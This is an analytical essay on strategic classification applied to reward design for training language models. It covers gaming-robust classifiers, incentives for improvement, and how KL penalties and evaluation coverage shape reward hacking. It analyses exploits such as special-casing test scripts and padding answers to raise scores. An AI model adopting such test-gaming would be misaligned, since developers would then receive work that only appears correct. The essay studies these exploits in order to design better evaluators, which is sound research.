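Jury now sets a threshold s_b for each cost and accepts y only if b₂(y) ≥ s_b for all of them. It has to guard every route, since people will use whichever one it leaves cheap. A person gets in if at least one route costs less than 2. When each threshold equals the lowest b₂ among the accepted attributes, the people finally accepted are therefore the union, over all k costs, of

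{x : b₁(x) > s_b − 2}

Hardt and colleagues derive this union in their appendix, but the error formula printed in Algorithm 2, which handles k costs, takes the minimum of the k tests. That would count people as accepted only if every route were worth its cost to them. An implementer should follow the derivation and take the maximum. Suppose both thresholds are 6 and a person's starting values are 5 for the first cost and 1 for the second. The first route costs 1, so the person takes it and is accepted. The printed formula counts them as rejected because their second value, 1, is below the 4 needed to make the second route worthwhile. Code that used the minimum would underestimate gaming and could set the thresholds too low.

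With m examples and k costs, Algorithm 2 tries all (m + 1)ᵏ combinations of candidate thresholds. For 1,000 examples, that is about a thousand combinations with one cost, a million with two and a billion with three. The number of examples needed grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k.

Any cost function on a finite population is a minimum of separable costs, but it may take as many as |X|² of them, one for each pair of start and destination. If the cost is a metric (it behaves like a distance) and everyone is within ε of one of n representatives, about n² separable costs approximate it to within 4ε. Even ten representatives would require about a hundred costs, far more than Algorithm 2 could handle in its basic form.

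### Why general costs are hard

Hardt and colleagues prove that for general metrics and any fixed η above zero, no efficient algorithm can get within 1/|X|^η of the strategic maximum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This margin shrinks as the population X grows. The result holds even if Jury knows everyone's correct label.

The proof turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a classification problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of m clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one literal true in every clause. In the classification problem, every move costs either 1.5, which people will pay, or 2.5, which they won't. The population contains

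- for each pair of clauses, a qualified group of size 2K, where K is a large number;
- for each literal in each clause, an unqualified group of size K(m − 1 − 1/m);
- for each two literals from different clauses that don't contradict each other, one "link" person, whom the group for that pair of clauses and the groups for both literals can afford to imitate;
- one enormous unqualified group that can afford to imitate any of the qualified groups.

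Jury can't accept the qualified groups directly, because the enormous group would then get in too. It can accept a link person, which lets in one qualified group but also two literal groups. Jury benefits from this only if many qualified groups get in through links that share a few literals.

With three clauses there are three qualified groups, worth 6K in total, and each literal group admitted adds 5K/3 to Jury's loss. If Jury can pick one literal per clause without contradiction, the three corresponding links together admit all the qualified groups and only three literal groups. Jury then gains 6K − 5K = K compared with rejecting everyone, minus three errors on the link people themselves. A fourth literal group would raise the loss to about 6.7K, more than the 6K that the qualified groups are worth. So Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only if the formula has a solution, and an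 efficient way to find near-optimal classifiers would also solve 3SAT.

The theorem describes the worst case and leaves open whether an efficient method could always come within, say, five percentage points. Even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that Jury can't improve by changing its verdict on any single data point, is hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PLS-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of local-search problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. This result also holds for metric costs and known labels.

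Restricting the classifier can help more than restricting the cost. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) examines linear classifiers when people value acceptance differently. Learning is efficient if everyone faces the same cost function and unqualified people want acceptance at least as much as qualified people do. Hardt and colleagues' game meets the second condition because acceptance is worth 2 to everybody. If the values can be arbitrary, minimising errors on the gamed training data becomes NP-hard, even when the cost is squared distance and some linear rule would make no errors. The same happens if each person has their own cost function. Another kind of learning algorithm might still be efficient in these cases.

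### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on 7,076 tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post tips about places. They kept the 15 of 60 features that earlier work had found most useful for detecting spam, and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1. Their cost function mainly represents lost revenue; for example, a spammer can easily delete a link, but the message may then be worthless. The function is linear, with three coefficients that they chose by hand and describe as rather arbitrary.

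| Coefficient | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Somewhat costly to decrease | Tips on the place, place rating, emails, contact information, URLs, phone numbers, numeric characters |
| 1 | Somewhat costly to increase | SentiStrength score (a measure of sentiment), combined-method score, ratio of followers to followees, followers |
| 0.1 | Cheap to increase | Words, distinct words, tips posted by the user, capital letters |

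A linear cost like this adds up all the changes before cutting off at zero, so changes can cancel out. A spammer who adds one standard deviation of URLs can gain one standard deviation of followers at zero cost. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) point out in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* that everyone can cross a linear boundary at zero cost unless the boundary lines up exactly with the cost weights.

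Under that cost, a classifier trained without regard to gaming would do very badly. To make the comparison fairer, Hardt and colleagues gave their algorithm the wrong cost function on purpose:

true cost = (1 − ε) max{0, α·(y − x)} + ε‖y − x‖²

assumed cost = max{0, α′·(y − x)}

The squared-distance term is not separable, so Algorithm 1 can't account for it. The weights α′ are the true weights α plus random noise, which rotated them by about 23 degrees in one comparison. The experiments also varied how far spammers would go to get a message through.

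The alternative was a standard linear support vector machine (SVM), which puts the boundary where it leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Algorithm 1 was more accurate than the SVM even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function had substantial errors.

Hardt and colleagues also built a hybrid that treats the SVM's classification as an attribute that is fairly hard to fake. It replaces the assumed weights α′ with (1 − γ)α′ + γβ, where β holds the SVM's coefficients. Setting γ = 0 gives the original algorithm, and γ = 1 gives the SVM with its threshold moved to allow for gaming. Mixtures often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. This may be the most practical idea in the experiment, since a designer can apply it to an existing classifier.

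However, no real spammers responded to these classifiers. The experimenters calculated the responses from the true cost function, so the results show how the algorithm performs when its assumed cost function is wrong, provided that spammers respond optimally.

Levanon and Rosenfeld later repeated the experiment and found less robustness. A classifier trained without regard to gaming was 81% accurate when nobody gamed it and about 54% accurate when spammers did (guessing would give 50%). Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% when squared distance made up almost none of the true cost, but quickly fell to 50% as that share grew. Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method stayed at about 80% once the share was at least 0.2, but it had the advantage of training with the correct cost function, which Algorithm 1 couldn't have used.

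Levanon and Rosenfeld train the classifier directly on the attributes people would have after responding to it. People change their attributes only if acceptance is within reach, so responses change abruptly at that threshold and gradient-based training gets no useful signal. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the sharp accept-or-reject step with a smooth curve, which lets them calculate how a small change in the classifier would shift each response. This works for many cost functions, but the score has to be linear in the attributes people can change.

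### Non-linear classifiers

Reward models and most other modern classifiers are neural networks, whose boundaries can curve. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that this changes the problem. Suppose people will move up to a Euclidean distance r to be accepted. If the boundary is straight, everyone who moves goes in the same direction, and the accepted region grows by a band of width r. Jury can undo this by shifting the boundary by r in that direction, so gaming need not reduce accuracy.

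A curved boundary changes shape as well. If its curvature at some point is κ, with positive values where the accepted region bulges outwards, then after gaming it becomes

κ′ = κ/(1 + rκ)

If r = 2, gaming expands an accepted disc of radius 1 to radius 3, so its curvature falls from 1 to 1/3. A rejected disc of radius 5 shrinks to radius 3, and a rejected disc of radius 1 disappears because everyone inside can get out. Sharp corners of the accepted region become arcs of radius 2.

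Some patterns of acceptance are therefore impossible, whatever classifier Jury publishes. Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can match practically any boundary, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that this no longer holds for the boundary that results after gaming. For example, imagine a qualified person at 0 on a line and unqualified people at −0.5 and 0.5. Without gaming, a network could classify all three correctly. If each person can move up to a distance of 2, any rule that accepts the person at 0 also accepts at least one of the others, so Jury can do no better than reject all three.

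A larger network won't fix errors of this kind, so a designer should find out what accuracy is attainable before adding capacity. Still, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found in simulations with overlapping classes that the best possible non-linear classifier clearly beat the best linear one under gaming.

To train a non-linear classifier against gaming, a designer has to compute how people would respond to it, and there is usually no formula for this. A common shortcut is to replace the accept-or-reject verdict with the network's score g and search for the z that maximises g(z) − c(x, z). Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) explain why this goes wrong in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*. Because the verdict has only two values, people won't make a change for which c(x, z) exceeds 2. That limit disappears when a score replaces the verdict. Some simulated people then move much too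 far, while others stop short of the boundary even though they could gain acceptance within the limit.

Geary and colleagues go back to the original problem, which is to find the cheapest z that the classifier accepts at a cost below 2. They combine the cost and the two conditions in one expression, called a Lagrangian:

c(x, z) − λ(g(z) − γ) + μ(c(x, z) − 2)

Here γ is a small margin, and λ and μ are nonnegative multipliers. The search repeatedly changes z to lower the expression and λ and μ to raise it. While z is on the rejected side, λ grows and pushes z towards acceptance. If the cost exceeds 2, μ grows and pulls z back. The search may find a response whose cost is only a local minimum, so a final check returns the person to the starting point unless the move succeeds and has a cost below 2.

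Because of that check, everyone the search moves could really have gamed the classifier. The number of people moved is therefore a lower bound on the number who could have, and of two checked searches, the one that moves more people is closer to that number. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) used this in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* to compare the methods on nine datasets without knowing the true responses. Against neural networks, the Lagrangian search found more gaming than the shortcut on eight of them. On a set of loan records, it moved 21% of people and the shortcut moved 5%.

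Even the better search may miss many people who could game the classifier. Geary and colleagues set the cost scale so that about half the people in each dataset could game a linear classifier trained on unaltered data, but against linear classifiers trained that way, their search moved only between 0.3% and 38% of people. A low count could therefore mean that a classifier is hard to game or that the search failed.

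They also use the Lagrangian in training. The loss l depends on the classifier's parameters θ directly and through the responses Δ, so its full gradient is

dl/dθ = ∂l/∂θ + (∂l/∂Δ)(∂Δ/∂θ)

The second term is the evaluator's counterpart to the steering term that Gauthier and colleagues derived for a policy that leads. Simpler methods omit it and alternate between computing responses and updating the classifier on the altered data. If this process converges, the resulting classifier is the best reply to the current responses. Anagnostides and colleagues match this outcome to a Nash equilibrium, so the evaluator may lose the leader's advantage.

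Training with the full gradient gave the highest accuracy under gaming on six of the nine datasets, by one to five percentage points over training that ignored gaming. On a seventh it tied with that baseline. On one of the other two, the full gradient reached 64% while the alternating method, using the same Lagrangian search, reached 86%, although Geary and colleagues call the improvement consistent. They measured accuracy against responses found by the two searches, so these figures also omit any gaming that both searches missed.

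Training for robustness can also lower accuracy when nobody games the classifier. In the 2025 experiments, a network trained on unaltered loan data was 74% accurate on unaltered data and 50% accurate against the Lagrangian search. Training against that search raised accuracy against it to 54% but lowered accuracy on unaltered data to 62%. All these networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 units in the 2026 experiments, and they classified rows in a table. For a reward model, computing the follower's response would mean training a policy, which takes far more computing than moving a point across a boundary.

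## Separating gaming from improvement

A strategy-robust classifier sorts people by what they were like before they responded to it. That suits a school that doesn't want to reward families for buying books they won't read, but developers train a policy because they want it to change. The designer of an evaluator therefore needs to know which changes are gaming, which are improvement, and which of the two a scoring rule will encourage.

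### Matching the admissions game to a training run

Most parts of the game that Hardt and colleagues defined have a counterpart in reward training.

| Admissions game | Reward training | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Scoring rule | Yes, though a score is a number and not a verdict |
| Attributes after the change | Response from the trained policy | Yes |
| Original attributes | Response from the reference policy | Loosely, because the reference policy can give many responses to one prompt |
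| Cost of changing attributes | KL penalty | Loosely, because the penalty applies to a shift in probabilities |
| True label, fixed before the change | Quality of the final response | No |

The population of applicants doesn't match the policy well either. In the admissions game each person decides alone, whereas one set of parameters produces the policy's responses to every prompt. A behavior that raises reward on some prompts can therefore spread to others where it doesn't.

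The label causes the most trouble, because it can change along with the score. In the earlier example with six people, a person with a score of 3 could raise it by 1.5 to reach a threshold of 4.5, and Jury counted that person's acceptance as an error. Suppose instead that the person raises the score by studying, and that anyone who reaches 4.5 is qualified. A threshold of 4.5 then leads to four qualified people and no errors. The threshold of 6, which was the best defence against gaming, leads to only three qualified people, because reaching it would take the person at 3 more effort than acceptance is worth. A designer who used the threshold of 6 in training could discourage the improvement that training is meant to produce.

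### Hidden qualities and hidden actions

Economists would call the admissions game a screening problem. The applicants' qualities are fixed but hidden, and the leader has to tell the applicants apart. In a hidden-action problem, the leader instead has to induce good behaviour that it can't fully observe. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of car insurance. The insurer sees a driver's claims but not how carefully they drive, and being insured may make the driver less careful.

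Reward design is mostly a hidden-action problem. The evaluator can read the whole response, but it often can't tell whether the policy solved the task or produced something that looks like a solution. Screening is a different problem and calls for different rules. A feature that nobody can change is very useful for screening, but Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a rule based only on such features would prevent gaming and also give nobody a reason to improve.

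A developer faces a screening problem again when training is finished and they must choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different times. The choice can't change any checkpoint's quality, so the developer only wants an accurate verdict, as Jury does. The same is true of choosing the best of several finished responses. The score used in training is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint, because every checkpoint has already adapted to it. If the developer uses the results to decide how to train the next policy, the choice becomes part of a slower hidden-action problem.

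### Which behaviour a scoring rule can induce

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an agent divides a budget of effort B among several actions, putting x_j into action j. The evaluator sees only features, and the value of feature i is

F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j)

Here α_ji is how much a unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i, and f_i is increasing and weakly concave. The evaluator publishes a rule that turns features into a score, and the agent chooses the effort that maximises the score. The rule must be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it.

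Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. An hour of study adds 2 to the test score and 2 to the homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If each counts for half, an hour of study adds 2 to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. With constant returns, studying is a best response for any test weight between one third and two thirds, even though it is the slower way to raise either score.

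Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5. The student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left, so no choice of weights will make this student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan generalise this with a number κ, the least effort needed to match or beat one unit of effort on the desired action in every feature. If κ is 1, no substitute takes less effort, and some weighted sum of the features will make the agent put all its effort into the desired action. If κ is below 1, no monotone rule will make the agent put any effort into it. So if no weighted sum works, a more elaborate monotone rule won't either.

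A combination of good actions is harder to induce than a single one. Suppose an hour of one good action adds 3 to the first feature, an hour of another adds 3 to the second, and an hour of a bad action adds 2 to both. The evaluator can induce either good action alone by rewarding only the feature it improves. It can't induce both together, because spending half an hour on each adds 1.5 to both features, and the bad action achieves the same in 45 minutes. Finding the best combination that a rule can induce is NP-hard in general.

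A policy has no effort budget of this kind, but the substitution argument still applies to the probabilities it assigns to responses. If a gamed response has every feature at least as high as a good response does, any monotone rule gives it at least as high a score. Training favours higher-scoring responses, so it can't raise the good response's probability relative to the gamed one's.

The designer then needs another feature, preferably one that good work raises along with the existing ones. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a restaurant can pay for favourable reviews to raise its rating or pay people to visit to raise its popularity, but serving better food would raise both. Similarly, a grader of mathematics could check the steps as well as the final answer, since a policy that has solved the problem gets both right and a lucky guess helps only with the answer.

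The model assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and that the evaluator knows every α. It also does not address pass/fail rules, which many test scripts use. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies such rules with agents who put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, and who may not fully understand the classifier or how the features affect one another.

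### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator already knows which actions are worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this knowledge is causal. In their example, a company favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source software. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Both explanations can produce the same correlation in past data, but rewarding contributions makes applicants more skilled only if the first is true.

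They measure the improvement that a classifier f encourages as

I(f) = average quality after people respond to f − average quality before

They say f incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. The average after the response is counterfactual. It is the average quality the same people would have if they changed their features and everything else about them took its natural course.

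Under this definition, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if it causes a lot of gaming. In the earlier padding example, rewarding each word raised average quality when β was 2, so it counts as encouraging improvement, although padded answers became about thirty times as common. When β was 1, the same rule lowered average quality, so it counts as encouraging gaming. A classifier that nobody responds to also counts as encouraging gaming, because I(f) is then zero. A designer should probably track particular kinds of response as well as the average.

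Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a feature that merely results from quality, rather than causing it, can still lead people to improve quality. In their example, X causes quality, quality causes Z, and the classifier rewards only Z. With one choice of costs that fits their formula, raising Z by 1.25 costs 0.78 if nothing else changes but only 0.63 if X also rises by 0.5, so people raise both, and quality rises by 0.5.

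A program can pass a test script by being correct or by special-casing the tests. Rewarding passes produces correct programs if correct programming is easier for the policy to learn than special-casing. The same script could therefore encourage improvement on easy problems and gaming on hard ones.

Miller and colleagues then prove that designing good incentives is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Suppose a method could take any data and cost function and either find a classifier that encourages improvement or correctly report that none exists. To test whether A causes B or B causes A, one could make B the quality to improve and choose a cost function that lets people change only A. The method will find a classifier if A causes B and report that none exists if B causes A. Repeating this for every linked pair of variables would reveal the direction of every cause. Past observations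 alone generally can't reveal those directions, so the method must use some other causal knowledge. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average value of its effect, which holds for a large class of models.

Miller and colleagues say these are not really hardness results, because experiments can supply the missing knowledge. An AI developer is unusually well placed to run these experiments. It can lengthen a response while keeping its content and have experts judge both versions, whereas a bank can't double an applicant's years of schooling to see whether they repay the loan.

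### Setting the standard when followers can improve

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, ask how much the best threshold changes if people's quality rises with their features. For a single feature they compare three thresholds: θ* is the most accurate if nobody responds, θ_s if people respond but their quality stays fixed, and θ_Imp if their quality rises. They state that

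θ* ≤ θ_Imp ≤ θ_s

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly, each person can raise their score by up to 2 points, and the chance of being qualified follows a logistic curve that passes 50% at a score of 5. Then θ* is 5, θ_Imp is about 6.7 and θ_s is 7. A designer who knows only how to guard against gaming would therefore choose 7, which is close to θ_Imp. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise find that θ_s is a better stand-in for θ_Imp than θ* is.

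They state that the ordering holds whenever the chance of being qualified rises strictly with the feature, but it seems to need a further condition. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the chance of being qualified is about 10% below 5, about 60% from 5 to 8 and nearly 100% above 8. If people can again raise their scores by up to 2, the best threshold against gaming is 7. But if they really improve, a threshold of 7 misjudges 17% of them and a threshold of 8 only 11%, because those who improve to reach 8 become almost certain to be qualified. So when quality jumps at a certain score, it can be worth setting the threshold there even if that is higher than the threat of gaming would justify.

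The model also assumes that features predict quality just as well after people respond as before. Under that assumption, buying books would make a child a better pupil. The assumption rules out the failure that Miller and colleagues warn about, so a designer should use these thresholds only for features already known to cause quality.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that affect an outcome from features that only predict it. Its example is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income may affect repayment directly, while education may predict repayment only because education and repayment both depend on social background. Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors once people are willing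 to change enough.

Suppose an applicant repays if their income in thousands, plus hidden circumstances worth between −10 and +10, is at least 50. Nobody with an income below 40 repays, everybody at 60 or above does, and in between it depends on the circumstances. The bank requires an income of 60. If applicants are willing and able to raise their incomes by up to 20, everyone between 40 and 60 reaches 60 and then repays. Those below 40 wouldn't have repaid, so the bank makes every decision correctly. Greater willingness to change makes perfect accuracy possible here, whereas in the admissions game unlimited willingness left Jury able only to accept or reject everybody.

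The result holds only if the outcome involves no further chance and the bank can observe people's true income. An evaluator usually has to infer a property such as correctness from the text, and a policy can game that inference. If chance affects the outcome, ignoring education throws away information, and the causal classifier has an advantage only if education would mislead the bank enough, once people respond, to outweigh that loss.

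Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studies people who can both improve and game a classifier, and seeks classifiers that accept qualified people, penalise gaming and still encourage improvement. Like the other two works, it gives weight to accurate classification. In reward training, accuracy matters only through the behaviour it leads to, so a score that misjudges many responses could still be better if it produces a policy that gives better answers.

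### Qualities that the evaluator doesn't measure

An evaluator that rewards only real improvements can still do harm if it doesn't measure some of them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees with several tasks. A teacher paid by test results may spend less time on skills that the test doesn't cover. When tasks compete for the same time, a stronger reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better with a weaker reward or a flat salary.

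Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI. They begin with five axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, N in all.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, with K less than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort.
- If the agent has T tools that it can combine, N is at least T plus a fixed fraction of the number of pairs of tools.

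Effort e_i produces quality g_i(e_i) with diminishing returns, and each dimension has a true weight w_i. The agent behaves as if it maximised the sum of the qualities with these weights instead:

λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation measures dimension i

(1 − λ)w_i if it doesn't

where r_i is the reward weight. The number λ, between 0 and 1, says how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation and not the designer's real aims. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

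If the first four axioms hold, unmeasured dimensions never get more than their ideal amount of effort, and the overall division of effort isn't ideal, which lowers the true value of the output (their Proposition 1). The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. If an unmeasured dimension got more than its ideal effort, all the others would have to as well for marginal returns to balance, and the total would exceed the budget.

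This argument is sound, but it covers less than Wang and Huang claim. The second and third conclusions can fail if some dimension deserves no effort, because the agent and the designer might then both choose to put all effort into the same measured dimension. The proof also requires at least one dimension with no reward weight. Wang and Huang say the result holds for every finite evaluation, and they count a single overall score as K = 1 because it is one number. But a single score that gave every dimension its true weight would cause no distortion.

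A small example contradicts the stronger claim in Corollary 1(b) that, if all dimensions have the same production function, a measured dimension gets too much effort exactly when its reward weight exceeds its true weight. Let an answer have three qualities, each with a true weight of 1 and an output equal to the square root of effort, and set λ to 0.5. The evaluator gives accuracy a reward weight of 1.2 and clarity a weight of 9, and doesn't measure concision. The effective weights are then 1.1, 5 and 0.5, and effort is proportional to their squares. Accuracy therefore gets about 5% of the effort, although the equal true weights call for a third.

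| Quality | Reward weight | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 33.3% | 4.6% |
| Clarity | 9 | 33.3% | 94.5% |
| Concision | None | 33.3% | 0.9% |

The policy puts far too little effort into accuracy, even though accuracy's weight in the reward is above its true weight, because effort on clarity raises the reward much more. The true value of the answer is about 26% below the best possible.

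The proof overlooks the fact that a change in the weights also changes how much an extra unit of effort is worth. A quality is over-supplied only if its ratio of effective to true weight exceeds

μ*/μ_FB

where μ* is the value to the agent of a little more budget, and μ_FB is the same value under the ideal division. In the example this comes to about 3, while accuracy's ratio is 1.1. Corollary 1(c), the matching claim about under-supply, fails in the same way. If the reward weights were 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity, accuracy would get 59% of the effort despite a reward weight below 1. Corollary 1(a), which ranks dimensions by effort according to their ratios, needs equal true weights, since a very important quality can have a low ratio and still get the most effort.

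The ranking is still reliable at its two ends. The qualities with the lowest ratio, which include all the unmeasured ones, never get more than their ideal effort, and by the same reasoning those with the highest ratio never get less. Qualities in between can get more or less than their ideal effort. Wang and Huang propose estimating the weights before deployment to predict which qualities will get too little effort. That could still be useful if the designer solves for the whole division of effort instead of comparing each reward weight with its true weight.

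All of this assumes that each kind of effort produces only one quality. Wang and Huang say, without a proof, that joint production would weaken the distortion but that under-investment would persist as long as the link between measured and unmeasured quality is imperfect. Suppose that work on clarity also makes answers more concise, so that

concision = 0.8 × √(effort on clarity) + 0.2 × √(effort on concision)

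With the same weights as before, effort aimed only at concision still falls below its ideal level. But concision ends up about 10% above its ideal, because the policy puts so much effort into clarity, which also improves concision. The loss of true value shrinks from 26% to 5%. Studying had the same advantage in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom, where it raised two marks.

Effort can also make an answer worse, as padding does. Wang and Huang's model doesn't capture this, because in it an unmeasured quality suffers only from neglect. They give length gaming as an example of over-investment, but the model requires every dimension to have a positive true weight, and extra length often has none.

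The fifth axiom leads to a second proposition, about agents that use tools. A hundred tools form 4,950 pairs, so the number of qualities to check could grow roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but Proposition 1, which they rely on, doesn't show that the loss grows with the unmeasured share. Thousands of unmeasured interactions might matter very little, or an agent might have to handle them well to get good results on the measured ones.

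### Whether an imperfect score can be safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already asked when a developer can maximise an imperfect score without any risk of lowering the true reward. They call the score and the true reward hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set has a higher average score than another but a lower average true reward. Otherwise, the score and the true reward are unhackable on that set.

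One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because cleaning fewer rooms never scores higher than cleaning more. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but language models sample their responses, and randomness makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose three responses have qualities of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 3, so the score ranks them correctly. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average quality of 1 and an average score of 1. A policy that gives the worst response 60% of the time and the best 40% of the time has a lower average quality, 0.8, but a higher average score, 1.2.

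Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If a set of policies leaves room for small changes of probability in every direction, any score that is unhackable on that set must be constant or rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds if the set includes only policies with nearly the highest possible score, or only nearly deterministic ones. A KL penalty doesn't seem to avoid this, because as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, the set of policies within any fixed divergence of it still leaves room for small changes in every direction.

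However, the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from the better one to the worse. Rule B in the padding example, which stopped rewarding length after 300 words, is hackable because a padded answer scores higher than a thin one despite being worse. Yet training with it raised average quality at all three values of β. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore small reversals or weight them by how likely training is to encounter them. Wang and Huang instead analyse where optimisation ends up, which gives more definite predictions but requires much stronger assumptions about how quality is produced.

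The strict definition is easier to satisfy when there are few policies to compare. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has an unhackable score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A developer choosing among five checkpoints only needs a score that doesn't reverse the order of any two of them, but such a score could still be unsafe to train against.

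## Working out what gaming costs the policy

A family that games the school's admissions rule has to pay for the books. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm uses what people would pay to reach the threshold to decide where to set it. A policy has no money to spend and doesn't get tired. So the evaluator's designer has to work out what, if anything, makes a gamed response costly, and whether it stays costly as training goes on.

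### What could count as a cost

The KL penalty is the closest counterpart to the price of books. Developers choose its weight β. They can also compute the penalty for any text exactly, because they have the probabilities that both models assign to it, whereas a school could never know its applicants' costs so precisely.

If an exploit is hard to find, it may never appear in a training run, but once it has appeared, that difficulty does almost nothing to limit it. An exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million responses takes about a million samples to find. Once training has raised its frequency to one response in ten, the next example takes only about ten samples, and the exploit may spread to other prompts without a new search.

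Effort and computing time count against the policy only if they lower its score. A developer might deduct points for length, say 0.1 per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). If an honest solution to a programming task takes 5,000 tokens and special-casing the tests takes 50, the honest solution loses 0.5 points and the exploit loses 0.005, so penalizing effort can encourage gaming.

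The evaluator can also create a cost by checking some responses and deducting points for gaming. If it catches an exploit 10% of the time and deducts 20 points each time, the exploit's average score falls by 2 points.

### The best response to a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let s(y) be the score of response y. The policy's objective is

Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

In the padding example, the best response multiplied each reference probability by exp(score/β). To see why, define

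π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* match, so the best response is π*.

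Suppose an honest response scores 1 and an exploit scores 3, and the reference policy gives the honest response 99.9% of the time and the exploit 0.1% of the time. The two-point gap multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(2/β).

| β | Exploit's share of responses | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 0.29 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 6.4 |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The exploit reaches half of all responses when exp(2/β) = 999, which gives β ≈ 0.29. A developer who lowers β from 0.5 to 0.2 to get more out of training would increase the exploit from a small share of responses to almost all of them.

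In the admissions game, people don't move if acceptance would cost them more than 2. Under a KL penalty, the first small shift away from the reference policy adds almost no penalty, so the exploit becomes more common at every value of β. Making an exploit rarer in the reference policy helps only modestly, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of its probability. If the reference policy produced this exploit once in a million responses instead of once in a thousand, the halfway point would fall only from 0.29 to about 0.145.

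The KL divergence needed to adopt an exploit depends on the total probability that the reference policy gives to all the responses that use it. A policy that always gives one exact text y has a KL divergence of −ln π_ref(y), which is 208 nats for a text of 300 tokens that each have a probability of one half. But an exploit such as special-casing the tests can be written in many ways. If together these have a reference probability of 0.001, the policy can switch to them entirely, keeping their relative frequencies the same, with a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

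### How an exploit becomes cheaper

The KL penalty measures distance from a reference policy, so its protection depends on the developer keeping the same reference. If the developer instead uses each trained policy as the reference for the next run, with β at 1 throughout, the first run raises the exploit's share from 0.1% to 0.7%, and the next four raise it to 5%, 29%, 75% and 96%. These five runs end exactly where a single run at β = 0.2 does, although no run moved far from its own reference. Each run also lowers the KL penalty for always using the exploit, which starts at 6.9 nats and is 4.9 after the first run. With the original model as the reference every time, the exploit's share would stay at 0.7%.

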